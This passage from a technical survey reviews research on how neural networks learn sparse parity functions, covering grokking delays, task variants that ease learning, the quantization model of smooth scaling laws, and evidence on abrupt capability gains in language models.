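Several 2026 studies ask whether the delay follows a general law. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved linear models in which some combinations of weights do not affect the training predictions. Only weight decay acts on these combinations, so they shrink on a time scale of

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

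steps, where η is the learning rate and β the momentum, the fraction of the previous update that carries over to the next. For the settings of Merrill and colleagues, with no momentum, this gives 1,000 steps, or about 32 passes over the data. Kim found the predicted scaling in modular addition as well, but did not derive it for networks that must first find the relevant inputs.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the role of weight size by controlling the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. In ordinary training on modular addition, networks grokked when the norm had fallen to a nearly constant value. Truong and colleagues then held the norm at a fixed multiple of that value by rescaling the weights after every step.

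| norm, relative to the ordinary value | median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so grokking does not require the norm to cross its ordinary value. A larger norm delayed the transition, and the runs in the last row would have looked like failures if training had stopped at 20,000 steps. Changing the norm only once and then letting training continue had little effect.

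They also found that stronger weight decay gave the same speed-up as holding the norm low. On sparse parities, networks again grokked at a consistent norm that depended on the weight decay but not on the learning rate. However, holding the norm above this value did not delay grokking as consistently as it did for modular addition, so the law for modular addition does not fully carry over to parities.

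In the solvable model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), weight decay changes the length of the delay before generalization and the final accuracy, but does not determine whether grokking occurs. The model does not have to learn which inputs matter, and the paper proposes studying ReLU networks on sparse parities as a next step.

### Attempts to shorten it

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* changes the gradient itself. The gradient of the hidden layer is a matrix G with one row per neuron and one column per input bit. A singular value decomposition writes G as a sum of separate directions, each multiplied by a number, its singular value. Plain SGD moves quickly along directions with large singular values and slowly along the others. The new method, EGD, keeps the directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1:

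G̃ = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G.

The table compares the two methods on three parities, all with batches of 32. The times are for reaching 95% accuracy, and the last column is Kim's time scale for the SGD runs, calculated without momentum.

| (n, k) | SGD, epochs | EGD, epochs | reduction in computing time | 1/(ηλ), steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 2) | 7,873 | 109 | 14.5 times | 100,000 |
| (100, 3) | 1,784 | 115 | 2.5 times | 2,381 |
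| (50, 4) | 5,273 | 254 | 5.0 times | 4,348 |

EGD needed 15 to 72 times fewer epochs, but each epoch took four to six times as long because of the decomposition. An approximation that takes less compute by keeping only the leading directions was often faster still, but it was sensitive to how many it kept. For k = 2, keeping 30 directions instead of 40 raised the number of epochs from 42 to 424. For k = 4, the approximation reached 95% in 176 epochs with 30 directions but never reached it with 40. Dividing each column of G by its length worked for k = 2 and k = 3 but failed for k = 4.

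The theory behind the method does not explain these gains. It covers a linear model with two input directions, where SGD learns slowly along the one that varies much less. In a uniform parity problem, all the input bits vary equally and independently. The gradient matrix of a ReLU network can still have very unequal singular values, but the theory does not show that the parity signal lies in the directions with small singular values.

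Larger steps may explain part of EGD's gain. SGD's gradient shrinks as the network fits the training set, whereas EGD resets the gradient's singular values to 1 as long as a batch's gradient is nonzero. SGD's settings may also matter. Its slowest run was on the parity with the fewest candidate sets, where the learning rate η and weight decay λ were also lowest, and ranking the three problems by SGD delay gives the same order as ranking them by 1/(ηλ). This match could be a coincidence, since there are only three problems and they also differ in n and k. The paper lists one learning rate and one weight decay per problem, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap a better-tuned SGD would close.

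Leon added seven mechanisms modelled on biological neurons to a standard network learning a (40, 3)-parity, then removed them in turn. Homeostasis and structural sparsification mattered most. Homeostasis raises a neuron's activation threshold if the neuron is active too often and lowers it if the neuron is active too rarely. Structural sparsification uses only the largest input weights and periodically reselects them. Both also helped on noisy XOR. On parities, though, limiting the number of input weights builds in a preference for functions of a few bits, much as sparse starting weights do, so part of the speed-up may come from this built-in information about the answer.

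## Changes to the task that make parities easier or harder

Researchers have relaxed the standard parity problem one condition at a time, changing the distribution or order of the inputs, the label, or the supervision. In several cases, the resources needed for learning grow as a power of n that no longer depends on k.

In several of the easier variants, the data let the learner do something close to flipping one input bit at a time and seeing how the label changes, which random examples do not allow.

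### Inputs that give away the relevant bits

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) kept half of the inputs uniform. In the other half, they set the k relevant bits to all +1 or all −1 and left the remaining bits uniform. Since k is odd, the label in this second half equals every relevant bit. Over the whole dataset, each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, while irrelevant bits have none. At n = 50, about 100 examples are enough to tell relevant bits from irrelevant ones.

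Gradient descent uses this signal in its first step, which enlarges the relevant weights of some neurons. The required width grows like k^7 and does not depend on n. However, the theorem holds only when k is at most about the tenth root of n, so even k = 7 requires hundreds of millions of input bits.

Fixed features still fail on the same data. If a predictor combines N features, each at most 1 in size, using weights of total norm B, then for some hidden set its hinge loss is at least

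½ − √N·B / (2^k·√2).

Either N or B must therefore grow exponentially with k. The uniform half of the data keeps the parity as hard to represent as before, and the other half only makes the relevant bits easy to locate. This implies that most of the difficulty for gradient descent under uniform inputs is locating those bits. However, constructing such data requires already knowing S.

### Biased inputs

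Biasing every bit in the same way requires no knowledge of S. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability p, so its mean is μ = 2p − 1. The covariance of the label with a relevant bit is then

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1),

and with an irrelevant bit it is exactly zero. The table shows how large the bias must be for this covariance to be useful.

| chance of +1 | μ | covariance, k = 3 | covariance, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
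| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.038 | 5 × 10^−14 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.4 × 10^−6 |
| 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.088 | 0.037 |

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that with a bias of about 1 − 1/k, the computation needed to find S is polynomial in n and k. But a network trained only on biased inputs does not learn the parity on uniform ones. With n = 100 and p = 0.975, a typical input has two or three −1s, while a uniform one has about 50, so the network is not trained on the kind of input it will be tested on.

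They therefore used a form of curriculum learning (training on easier examples before harder ones), with biased inputs first and uniform ones second. A ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons learned a (100, 20)-parity, which has about 5 × 10^20 candidate sets, in 16,000 epochs. Without a curriculum, the same network showed no useful correlation with the parity after 25,000 epochs.

The error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% during the first stage and dropped quickly once the second stage began. The experimenters determined the length of this plateau by choosing how long to train on biased inputs. When they reduced the bias gradually instead, the error fell slowly without a plateau.

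Cornacchia and Mossel prove that, for even k up to n, a two-stage curriculum can learn the parity in about n³k⁸ operations. The result uses a special loss, large batches and a convenient starting point. For the more usual hinge loss, their bound is about n^19. Neither exponent of n grows with k, whereas the statistical query bound under uniform inputs is n^k.

The curriculum method depends on the rule being the same for all inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel also define Hamming mixtures, in which the label is the parity of one set when the input has few +1s and the parity of a different set when it has many. When the second set grows with n, for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent cannot learn with polynomial resources. The biased stages train the network only on the first parity, which does not help it learn the second.

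### Putting the sparse examples first

In practice, a learner usually has a fixed dataset and cannot choose the distribution its labelled examples come from. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies datasets in which a fraction ρ of the inputs are sparse (most bits are +1) and the rest are uniform. The learner can pick out the sparse inputs by counting −1s, without knowing S, and train on them first.

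The experiments with n = 100 mostly used μ = 0.98, which gives an average of one −1 per sparse input. About 37% of sparse inputs then have exactly one −1. The label is the product of the relevant bits, so if it is also −1, that bit must be relevant. If 1% of 100,000 examples are sparse, each relevant bit is the only −1 in about four of them.

When only a small fraction ρ of the examples are easier ones, mixing them into random batches means they contribute little to the average gradient. Abbe and colleagues prove that if ρ is below n^(−4), a curriculum that starts with the easier examples needs about n steps, while ordinary noisy training of a network of similar size needs at least about n² steps when the parity has k ≥ 6 bits. Their lower bound requires batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, which is 10^16 for n = 100, so it demonstrates the effect in principle but is weak evidence about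 realistic training.

The experiments used a setup closer to practice, in which a network with four hidden layers learned 5-bit parities on 100 bits. All layers were trained together, with ten random seeds per setting. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed, most clearly at ρ = 0.01. When only one input in 10,000 was sparse, ordinary training needed a million examples, the same as with uniform inputs alone.

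With fresh batches, the number of steps under the curriculum did not depend on ρ, the fraction of sparse inputs, while ordinary training took longer as ρ fell. The curriculum hurt at ρ = 0.5, presumably because ordinary batches already contained plenty of sparse inputs. It made little difference when the "sparse" inputs were nearly uniform (μ = 0.02). The order of examples therefore matters only when the data contain a signal that random mixing dilutes.

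### Consecutive examples that differ by one bit

A dataset can also reveal the relevant bits through the order of its examples alone. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* by Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), the inputs come from a random walk that, at each step, either stays in place or flips one randomly chosen bit. Each input on its own is uniformly distributed, so shuffling the examples would remove this information.

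When successive examples come from a random walk that flips one randomly chosen input bit at each step, the label changes only if the flipped bit is in S, the set of k relevant bits. A learner that records which flips change the label finds all of S once each relevant bit has flipped at least once, which takes on the order of n log k steps. For n = 50 and k = 3, this takes about 92 steps on average.

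A network can use the same information if its loss compares changes. The temporal-difference loss penalizes the gap between the change in the label and the change in the network's output from one example to the next. With all hidden weights starting at zero, the first gradient for weight j is proportional to the sum over time of

(change in label) × (change in x_j).

This product is zero for every irrelevant bit. For a relevant bit, it is +4 or −4 at each flip. The sum therefore drifts randomly away from zero, and the weights that have moved identify the relevant bits. The signal is in the size of these movements, which average zero, so an ordinary correlation would miss it.

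Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained this way learns any function of k bits, for fixed k, from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length n. The guarantee is far from practical because the required number of steps grows like 1/ε^18, where ε controls the chance of failure.

They also prove that random-walk data help noisy gradient descent little when the batches are very large and the loss is a standard convex one that scores each example separately, because averaging over a long stretch of the walk makes the batch look like a uniform sample. This bound rules out training in about n steps only when k is above 6 and batches are larger than about n^7.

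Their experiments used a 5-bit parity with n = 50 and batches of one example. A deep network learned it from random-walk data but not from independent inputs. The ordinary square loss also worked on the random walk, and sometimes did better than the temporal-difference loss. The theory does not explain this. It may be that, with batches of one, successive updates use neighbouring inputs, so the network implicitly compares them.

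### Many noisy copies of a few bits

Redundancy among the inputs can remove the dependence on n almost entirely. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) divides the n inputs into clusters, where each input is a noisy copy of its cluster's hidden bit. The label depends only on the hidden bits.

The parity experiment divided the inputs into three clusters, each with its own hidden bit, and the label was the product of the three hidden bits. Each input was a noisy copy of its cluster's bit, disagreeing with it with probability 0.2. A ReLU network with 1,000 neurons, trained with ordinary SGD on fresh batches of 64, needed about the same number of examples for all sufficiently large n. It needed more as the disagreement rate approached ½, where the copies carry no information about the hidden bits.

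In this problem, with n = 300 and three clusters of 100 inputs, the parity of any three inputs taken one from each cluster has a correlation of 0.6³ = 0.216 with the label. One million of the 4.5 million possible triples, about 22%, are therefore useful, compared with only one triple in a (300, 3)-parity.

The accompanying theorem requires only about log² n examples when the copies are reliable enough, but it keeps the number of hidden bits N fixed and uses a width proportional to 2^N. The difficulty therefore comes from N instead of n. If there were 50 clusters and the label depended on three of them, the learner would again have to find three bits out of 50, this time from noisy copies.

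### Staircases and leaps

The label itself can also contain easier clues. Compare two targets at n = 50:

- x₁x₂x₃, the ordinary parity;
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, called a staircase because each term adds one bit to the previous one.

The parity x₁x₂x₃ and the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three bits of an n-bit input, and any method that fits a linear model on fixed features needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) shows that a wide two-layer network trained by SGD can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from a number of examples proportional to n.

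The staircase lets the network find one bit at a time. Its correlation with x₁ is 1, so the weights on x₁ grow first. Whether a neuron is active then depends on x₁, so its slope contains a part proportional to x₁. In the gradient for the weight on x₂, the second term of the target contributes the average of

x₁x₂ · x₂ · x₁ = 1,

multiplied by a constant that does not shrink with n. The weights on x₂ now grow, and the third term then reveals x₃ in the same way. For the parity alone, the first gradient on the relevant weights is only of order 1/n, and the network has to find all three bits together.

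| at n = 50 | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| correlation with x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| candidates to check | 19,600 triples | 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 bits |
| growth of SGD steps | n² = 2,500 | n = 50 |
| largest number of new bits in one term | 3 | 1 |

The step counts leave out constants and logarithms, so only their ratio is meaningful.

The last row is the leap complexity, which Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define in *SGD learning on neural networks*. To compute it, write the target as a sum of parities and put the terms in some order. For each term, count the bits that appear in no earlier term, and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest such count over all orders. A parity of k bits has leap k, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2.

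One conjecture is that online SGD on an ordinary network needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a target of leap L, or about n steps if L is 1. Adding a single term to the target can therefore change the number of steps. A 4-bit parity would need about n³ steps, but only about n if the target also contains the parity of two of those bits. At n = 50, that is about 2,500 times fewer steps.

The conjecture excludes certain combinations of coefficients because some symmetric staircases are not learned in about n steps. The proof covers a class of targets with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD. For uniform bits, the evidence includes a simulation with n = 100 and a four-term target whose terms have 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The test error fell in separate drops, with a plateau before each new group of bits was learned, so one run can contain several plateaus like those in parity training.

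When the target is a sum of parities, a curriculum helps with only part of it. In the mixed-input experiments, training first on sparse examples sped up learning of the 5-bit term in x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆…x₁₁, but not of the 6-bit term. It hardly helped on ½(x₁x₂ + x₁…x₆).

### Supervising the intermediate steps

A teacher can provide the same information as a staircase by labelling each step of the calculation. To compute the parity of eight bits, one can multiply them in four pairs, multiply the four results in two pairs, and then multiply the last two numbers. If the training data include every intermediate product, the learner only has to learn two-bit parities.

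For n = 1,000 and k = 8, there are about 2.4 × 10^19 possible sets of eight bits. Each of the four first-level products involves one of 499,500 pairs, so testing every pair for all four products takes about two million tests. The later levels add few tests because they combine at most four known results. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to kn².

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyses this decomposition for a one-layer Transformer that uses chain of thought, generating the intermediate results one after another before its answer. If the loss includes the intermediate parities and the model is given the correct earlier steps during training, it learns the parity in one gradient update. It can also learn efficiently while generating the whole chain itself if extra training data are used to check the intermediate steps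 for consistency. Without intermediate supervision, gradient methods of limited precision need a very large number of steps.

The gain comes from training labels on the intermediate steps, because a model that writes out steps but receives feedback only on the final product still has to find all k bits from one number. Whoever writes these labels must already know S, as with the leaked inputs of Daniely and Malach. For parities, S is what the model is supposed to learn, but for many human tasks, such as arithmetic, worked solutions already exist.

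### Parities of nearly all bits

The number of candidate sets grows with the order k up to about n/2 and then shrinks, so raising k does not always make the problem harder. At k = n only one set remains, and the only question is whether the network can compute the parity from its starting weights.

With random-sign starting weights, the gradient depends on the Fourier coefficients of the majority function, whose coefficient on a set of j bits is the same size as its coefficient on n + 1 − j bits. For n = 51 and k = 50, the gradient of the equal-weight neuron is therefore about 0.056 in size on the one irrelevant bit and 0.0011 on each of the 50 relevant bits. The gap of 0.055 is exactly the same as for k = 2, but the larger gradient now marks the bit to leave out.

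The coefficient on all 51 bits is large because the neuron's weighted sum determines their parity. With weights of +1 and −1, the sum is n minus twice the number of positions where the input and weight have different signs. Inputs just above and just below the neuron's threshold therefore have opposite parities, and this difference doesn't cancel in the average. With normally distributed weights, inputs with nearly equal sums have mixed parities, and the average is close to zero.

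*Learning High-Degree Parities* shows that training succeeds from random-sign weights but not from normal ones. Training still succeeds if normal noise with a standard deviation of order 1/n is added to the random signs, but noise with a large enough constant standard deviation prevents learning. This failure occurs for the full parity, which is a single fixed function, so the number of candidate parities cannot be the cause. By contrast, Cornacchia and Mossel biased the inputs and obtained a guarantee for even values of k up to n.

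### How often real data resemble the easier variants

Real inputs are rarely uniform and independent, but this alone does not make a task easy. The best evidence that real inputs are redundant is their low estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how the data vary. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates of about 15 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 50 for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

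They also trained a network to recognize three types of blood cell from gene expression, using about 12,000 cells. The genes formed correlated blocks, as in their model. For a given number of training cells, accuracy was almost the same for all inputs of 200 or more genes, so extra redundant genes barely affected it. But the three cell types were already well separated in a two-dimensional plot of the data, so the task does not involve a hidden interaction like a parity.

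There is less evidence for the other variants. Video, medical records and environmental measurements are correlated in time, but successive observations usually differ in many variables at once, and Cornacchia and colleagues leave that case to future work. For biased inputs, Cornacchia and Mossel suggest that images with plain backgrounds might serve as the easy examples when the task is to find a small object, but they did not test this.

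For gradient descent, what matters most about real targets is whether they contain low-order terms, and the tabular benchmark that Edelman and colleagues used gives indirect evidence on this. A standard decision tree chooses each split by how much one column improves its predictions, and on a uniform parity no single column helps until the tree has split on all the other relevant ones. Random forests still did well against the networks on this benchmark, which suggests that individual columns in those tables usually help predict the target on their own.

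## Many parities learned together and smooth scaling curves

When a network learns one parity, its error plateaus and then drops suddenly. The average loss of large language models falls smoothly as the models grow, roughly as a power of their size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured this on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. For the six smallest models, the loss was proportional to N^−0.083, where N is the number of parameters, so halving it would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. The largest model did not fit this trend. They proposed that such a smooth curve could be the sum of many sudden drops at different points, and they built a task out of sparse parities to test the idea.

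### How staggered drops add up

Their quantization model makes three assumptions:

- Prediction relies on many separate skills, which they call quanta, and a network has either learned a given skill or not.
- Networks learn the most useful skills first.
- The share of examples that need skill i is proportional to i^−(α+1), for some constant α > 0.

Suppose each example needs only one skill, and each unlearned skill adds the same amount to the loss on its examples. Once a network has learned the first q skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the total share of the others, which falls like q^−α. The remaining step is to relate q to the resources spent on training:

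- If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, q is proportional to N and the loss falls like N^−α.
- If every skill needs the same number of its own examples, a training set of m examples is enough for about m^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the loss falls like m^(−α/(α+1)).
- If the steps needed for a skill are inversely proportional to its frequency, the same exponent applies to the number of steps T.

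For example, if α = 1 and there are infinitely many tasks, task i has a share of the examples proportional to 1/i², and the network learns that task all at once at time i². The loss starts at 1.

| task just learned | time | loss afterwards | share of the remaining loss removed | loss × √time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.392 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.240 | 39% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.135 | 22% | 0.54 |
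| 8 | 64 | 0.071 | 12% | 0.57 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.037 | 6% | 0.59 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.009 | 1.6% | 0.60 |

The last column levels off, so the loss falls like 1/√time, as the formula α/(α+1) = ½ predicts. Each task is still learned in a single instant. The curve looks smooth because each successive drop is a smaller fraction of the remaining loss.

The shape of the total loss curve depends on the task frequencies. If all tasks were equally common, the network would learn them all at the same time and the total loss would have one sharp drop. If each task were half as common as the one before, the network would learn task i at time 2^i, and each drop would halve the loss. The total loss would then follow 1/time on average but look like a staircase however long training lasted.

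### Five hundred parities in one network

In the multitask sparse parity problem, an input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 hidden sets of three task bits. The label is the parity of the selected set. Michaud and colleagues set α = 0.4, which makes the first task account for about 35% of the examples and the last for about 0.006%. A batch of 20,000 examples therefore contains, on average, about 6,900 examples of the first task and one of the last.

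The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and trained for 200,000 steps using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. In the experiments on network size, the width ranged from 10 to 500 neurons and the networks trained on fresh examples. In the experiments on the amount of data, the networks trained on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, and each was measured at the point in training when its test loss was lowest.

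The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, with the timing varying by task, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. Larger networks and larger training sets solved more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The same mechanism can thus produce both sudden drops in loss on single tasks and a smooth decline in the average, at least when the data have this structure.

The exponents agree less well with the theory. For steps, the model predicts 0.29 at α = 0.4, but the measured value was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time to learn a task scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare tasks were learned earlier than expected. By the derivation above, this correction raises the predicted exponent to only 0.35.

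The finite list of tasks may account for some of the rest, because the total loss reaches zero after task 500, whereas a power law never does. With 500 tasks and α = 0.4, the local exponent of the loss as a function of the number of tasks learned is about 0.5 after 10 tasks and 0.84 after 100. A fitted exponent therefore depends on which part of the curve it covers.

When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the parameter exponent was below the prediction for small α and above it for large α. The data exponent was above the prediction for small α, but the number of tasks learned grew with m as predicted when they included tasks that the networks learned after reaching their lowest test loss.

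Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, connected this picture to training dynamics with a model that represents each task's parity as a ready-made function multiplied by two trainable weights. The product of the two weights follows an S-shaped curve, like those Saxe and colleagues found in linear networks, at a rate proportional to the task's frequency. The model gives the same exponents as the quantization model for steps, data and parameters. If compute is steps times parameters and is divided optimally between them, the exponent for compute is α/(α+2), or 0.17 at α = 0.4.

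The parities are built into the model, so it does not have to find any hidden bits. Nam and colleagues compensated for this with one constant fitted to a real network trained on a single task. The model then predicted when a network of width 1,000 would learn each of five tasks, with three relevant bits out of 32 and α = 0.6. The fifth task is 13 times rarer than the first, so the predictions span a wide range of times. One constant is enough because all five tasks are equally hard.

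### A theorem for many directions at once

In multitask sparse parity, the control bits ensure that no example involves two tasks. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for a problem in which every example involves all the skills. The input consists of d independent normally distributed numbers, and the target is

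a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x),

where the directions v are perpendicular to one another and the strengths a decrease. This is not a parity problem. The inputs are not bits, the target is a real number instead of a sign, and each skill is a direction instead of a hidden set.

The function σ is symmetric, and its expansion in Hermite polynomials, which for normal inputs play much the same role as parities do for bits, has no terms below degree 4. With the degree-4 polynomial alone, the squared overlap u between a neuron and its direction grows as

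u' = 8a·u²,

which is the equation for the squared weights in the disjoint-PolyNet with k = 4, with 8a in place of 2. The overlap therefore has the same kind of plateau, which ends near time 1/(8a·u₀), where u₀ is the overlap at the start. A weaker direction has a longer plateau, and learning it lowers the loss in proportion to a².

The difficult part of the proof is showing that the neurons do not interfere with one another. During the plateau, their interactions are negligible because the starting weights are very small. Once a neuron has learned a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the gradient of the square loss, so the other neurons can learn different ones. The proof covers ordinary online SGD that trains both layers at once.

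If the strengths fall like p^−β with β > ½, the loss falls like t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons. The remaining loss is then about r^(−(2β−1)) for a network of width r, up to logarithms. For β = 0.8, the loss falls with exponents 0.75 in t and 0.6 in r.

In the notation of the quantization model, α equals 2β − 1. The exponent for time is therefore 2α/(α+1), twice the earlier value, because the time to learn a direction grows only with the square root of 1/a². When the learning rate is tuned to the number of examples instead of held fixed, the exponent halves and the two models agree.

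The theorem covers learning all P directions only when d is at least of order P^24, which is 10^24 for ten directions. But when Ren and colleagues ran a simulation with d = 2,048 and P = 1,024, using exact gradients, the loss still fell with compute at roughly the predicted rate. Staggered plateaus can evidently add up to a power law well outside the conditions of the proof. This plausibly carries over to parities, but the theorem does not account for how hard it is to find a hidden set of bits.

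### Tasks that compete for the optimizer

Plain SGD adds the gradients of different tasks, so learning one task need not delay another. Adam rescales each weight's step, which makes the tasks compete. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a two-layer network with Adam on two independent parities, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task began to improve quickly only after the network had finished learning the more frequent one, and it took about twice as long, rather than ten times as long.

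Their explanation is easiest to see when an optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient entry. While the frequent task has much larger gradients, it determines nearly all the signs, and the rare task has almost no influence. Once the network has learned the frequent task, that task's gradient vanishes and the rare task gets full-size updates. In the extreme case, the network learns tasks one at a time at a constant pace, and the loss after T steps falls as T^−α instead of T^(−α/(α+1)). At α = 0.4, the exponent is −0.40 instead of −0.29.

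They repeated the 500-task experiment with several Adam settings and a network of 300 neurons. With the best settings, most exponents for steps lay between the two predictions, and neither formula fitted exactly. Interaction between tasks therefore changes the exponent without making the total less smooth.

Published fits for Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models, do not show which of the two formulas is more accurate. Liu, Liu and colleagues quote a parameter exponent of 0.34 from both the original analysis and a later one, but the data exponent is 0.28 in the original and 0.37 in the later one. For a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the one-at-a-time model predicts 0.34.

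### Does language divide into skills?

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They examined the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The quantization model is consistent with this if most tokens rely on several skills, though they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

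"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" then looked for individual skills by grouping 10,000 tokens on which the smallest model's gradients were similar. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank with an exponent of −1.24, compared with −1.08 predicted from the scaling curve, and the paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the multitask parity problem, where the right answer is −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. That error of about 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap between the measured and predicted exponents for the token groups.

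*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model treats skills as independent, ignoring how they build on one another, and that the skills it finds after training often have no clear interpretation. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a dependency graph might be more realistic. They also acknowledged that their model treats parameters and data as separate limits, although in practice more of one can partly make up for less of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) addresses this limitation with a joint law in which both resources determine how many skills a model learns, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

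*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the model to argue that a more expressive architecture should scale better, since it can learn more tasks with the same parameters and text. This is a practical use of the model, but it does not test whether language consists of discrete tasks.

A rival account explains smooth scaling without jumps. If the data lie near a smooth surface of low dimension, the loss can fall as a power law because a larger network approximates a function on that surface more accurately. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* combines the two accounts using percolation theory, the physics of how random connections form clusters. Depending on the conditions, its artificial datasets consist of one dominant surface or of many separate clusters with power-law sizes. These clusters could explain the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues assume, but it is not yet known whether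 natural text resembles them.

### What the total leaves open

In the parity experiment, learning a single task barely changes the mean loss. If each unsolved task has a loss of 1 bit, the loss from guessing, then a network that has learned 99 of the 500 tasks has a mean loss of 0.0652 bits. Learning the next task perfectly lowers the mean to 0.0647, a drop of 0.8%. The mean would fall by the same amount if the network improved by 0.8% on each of the 401 unsolved tasks. A smooth mean loss curve is compatible with both, so it doesn't show whether individual abilities improve gradually or arrive suddenly.

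Telling the cases apart requires measuring the loss on each skill separately, which parity tasks allow by design. For language models, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, group examples whose loss changes in similar ways during training and find sudden improvements that do not show in the average loss. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a masked language model whose validation loss fell smoothly while its use of different context lengths improved in separate jumps.

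Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it helps predict the training text. This works for their parity tasks partly because each has three relevant bits. By the n^(k−1) estimate, a 4-bit parity on 100 bits needs about 100 times as many of its own examples as a 3-bit one. If the most frequent task had four relevant bits and learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the network would solve it at about the same time as the 27th most frequent task. Forecasting an ability therefore requires estimating its difficulty as well as its frequency.

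## Evidence on abrupt capability gains in language models

Researchers who describe a language model's capability gains as "abrupt" may be comparing steps within one training run, models of different sizes, different amounts of data, or different ways of scoring the same answers.

| What varies | Parity networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| training steps | error stays near 50%, then drops | the loss of BERT, a 2018 language model, falls steeply within 10,000 steps |
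| model size | on small training sets, wider networks go from never succeeding to always succeeding | GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition jumps at 13 billion parameters |
| amount of data | with too few examples, the network never learns | a small model learns an exam format only with enough examples of it |
| scoring rule | little effect, because the answer is one bit | exact-match accuracy jumps while accuracy per digit rises gradually |

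Networks trained on sparse parities improve abruptly as training steps, network size or data increase. When every batch is new, more steps also mean more data. Language models being compared usually differ in both size and computation, so it is hard to tell which produced a jump.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Researchers saw abrupt capability gains in language models before the phenomenon had a name. Boaz Barak, one of the parity researchers, recalls in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) that the first GPT model's ability to recognize positive and negative sentences jumped at some point during training.

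Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It follows that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their list of cases gives the scale at which each ability first appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
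| four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 failed this task at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later succeeded when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

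These thresholds are rough. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so an ability listed at 175 billion could have begun anywhere in that range. Wei and colleagues also warn that better data or training can move a threshold. Chinchilla scored above chance on MMLU, as Gopher did, with a quarter of the parameters and similar training computation.

### The scoring rule as an explanation

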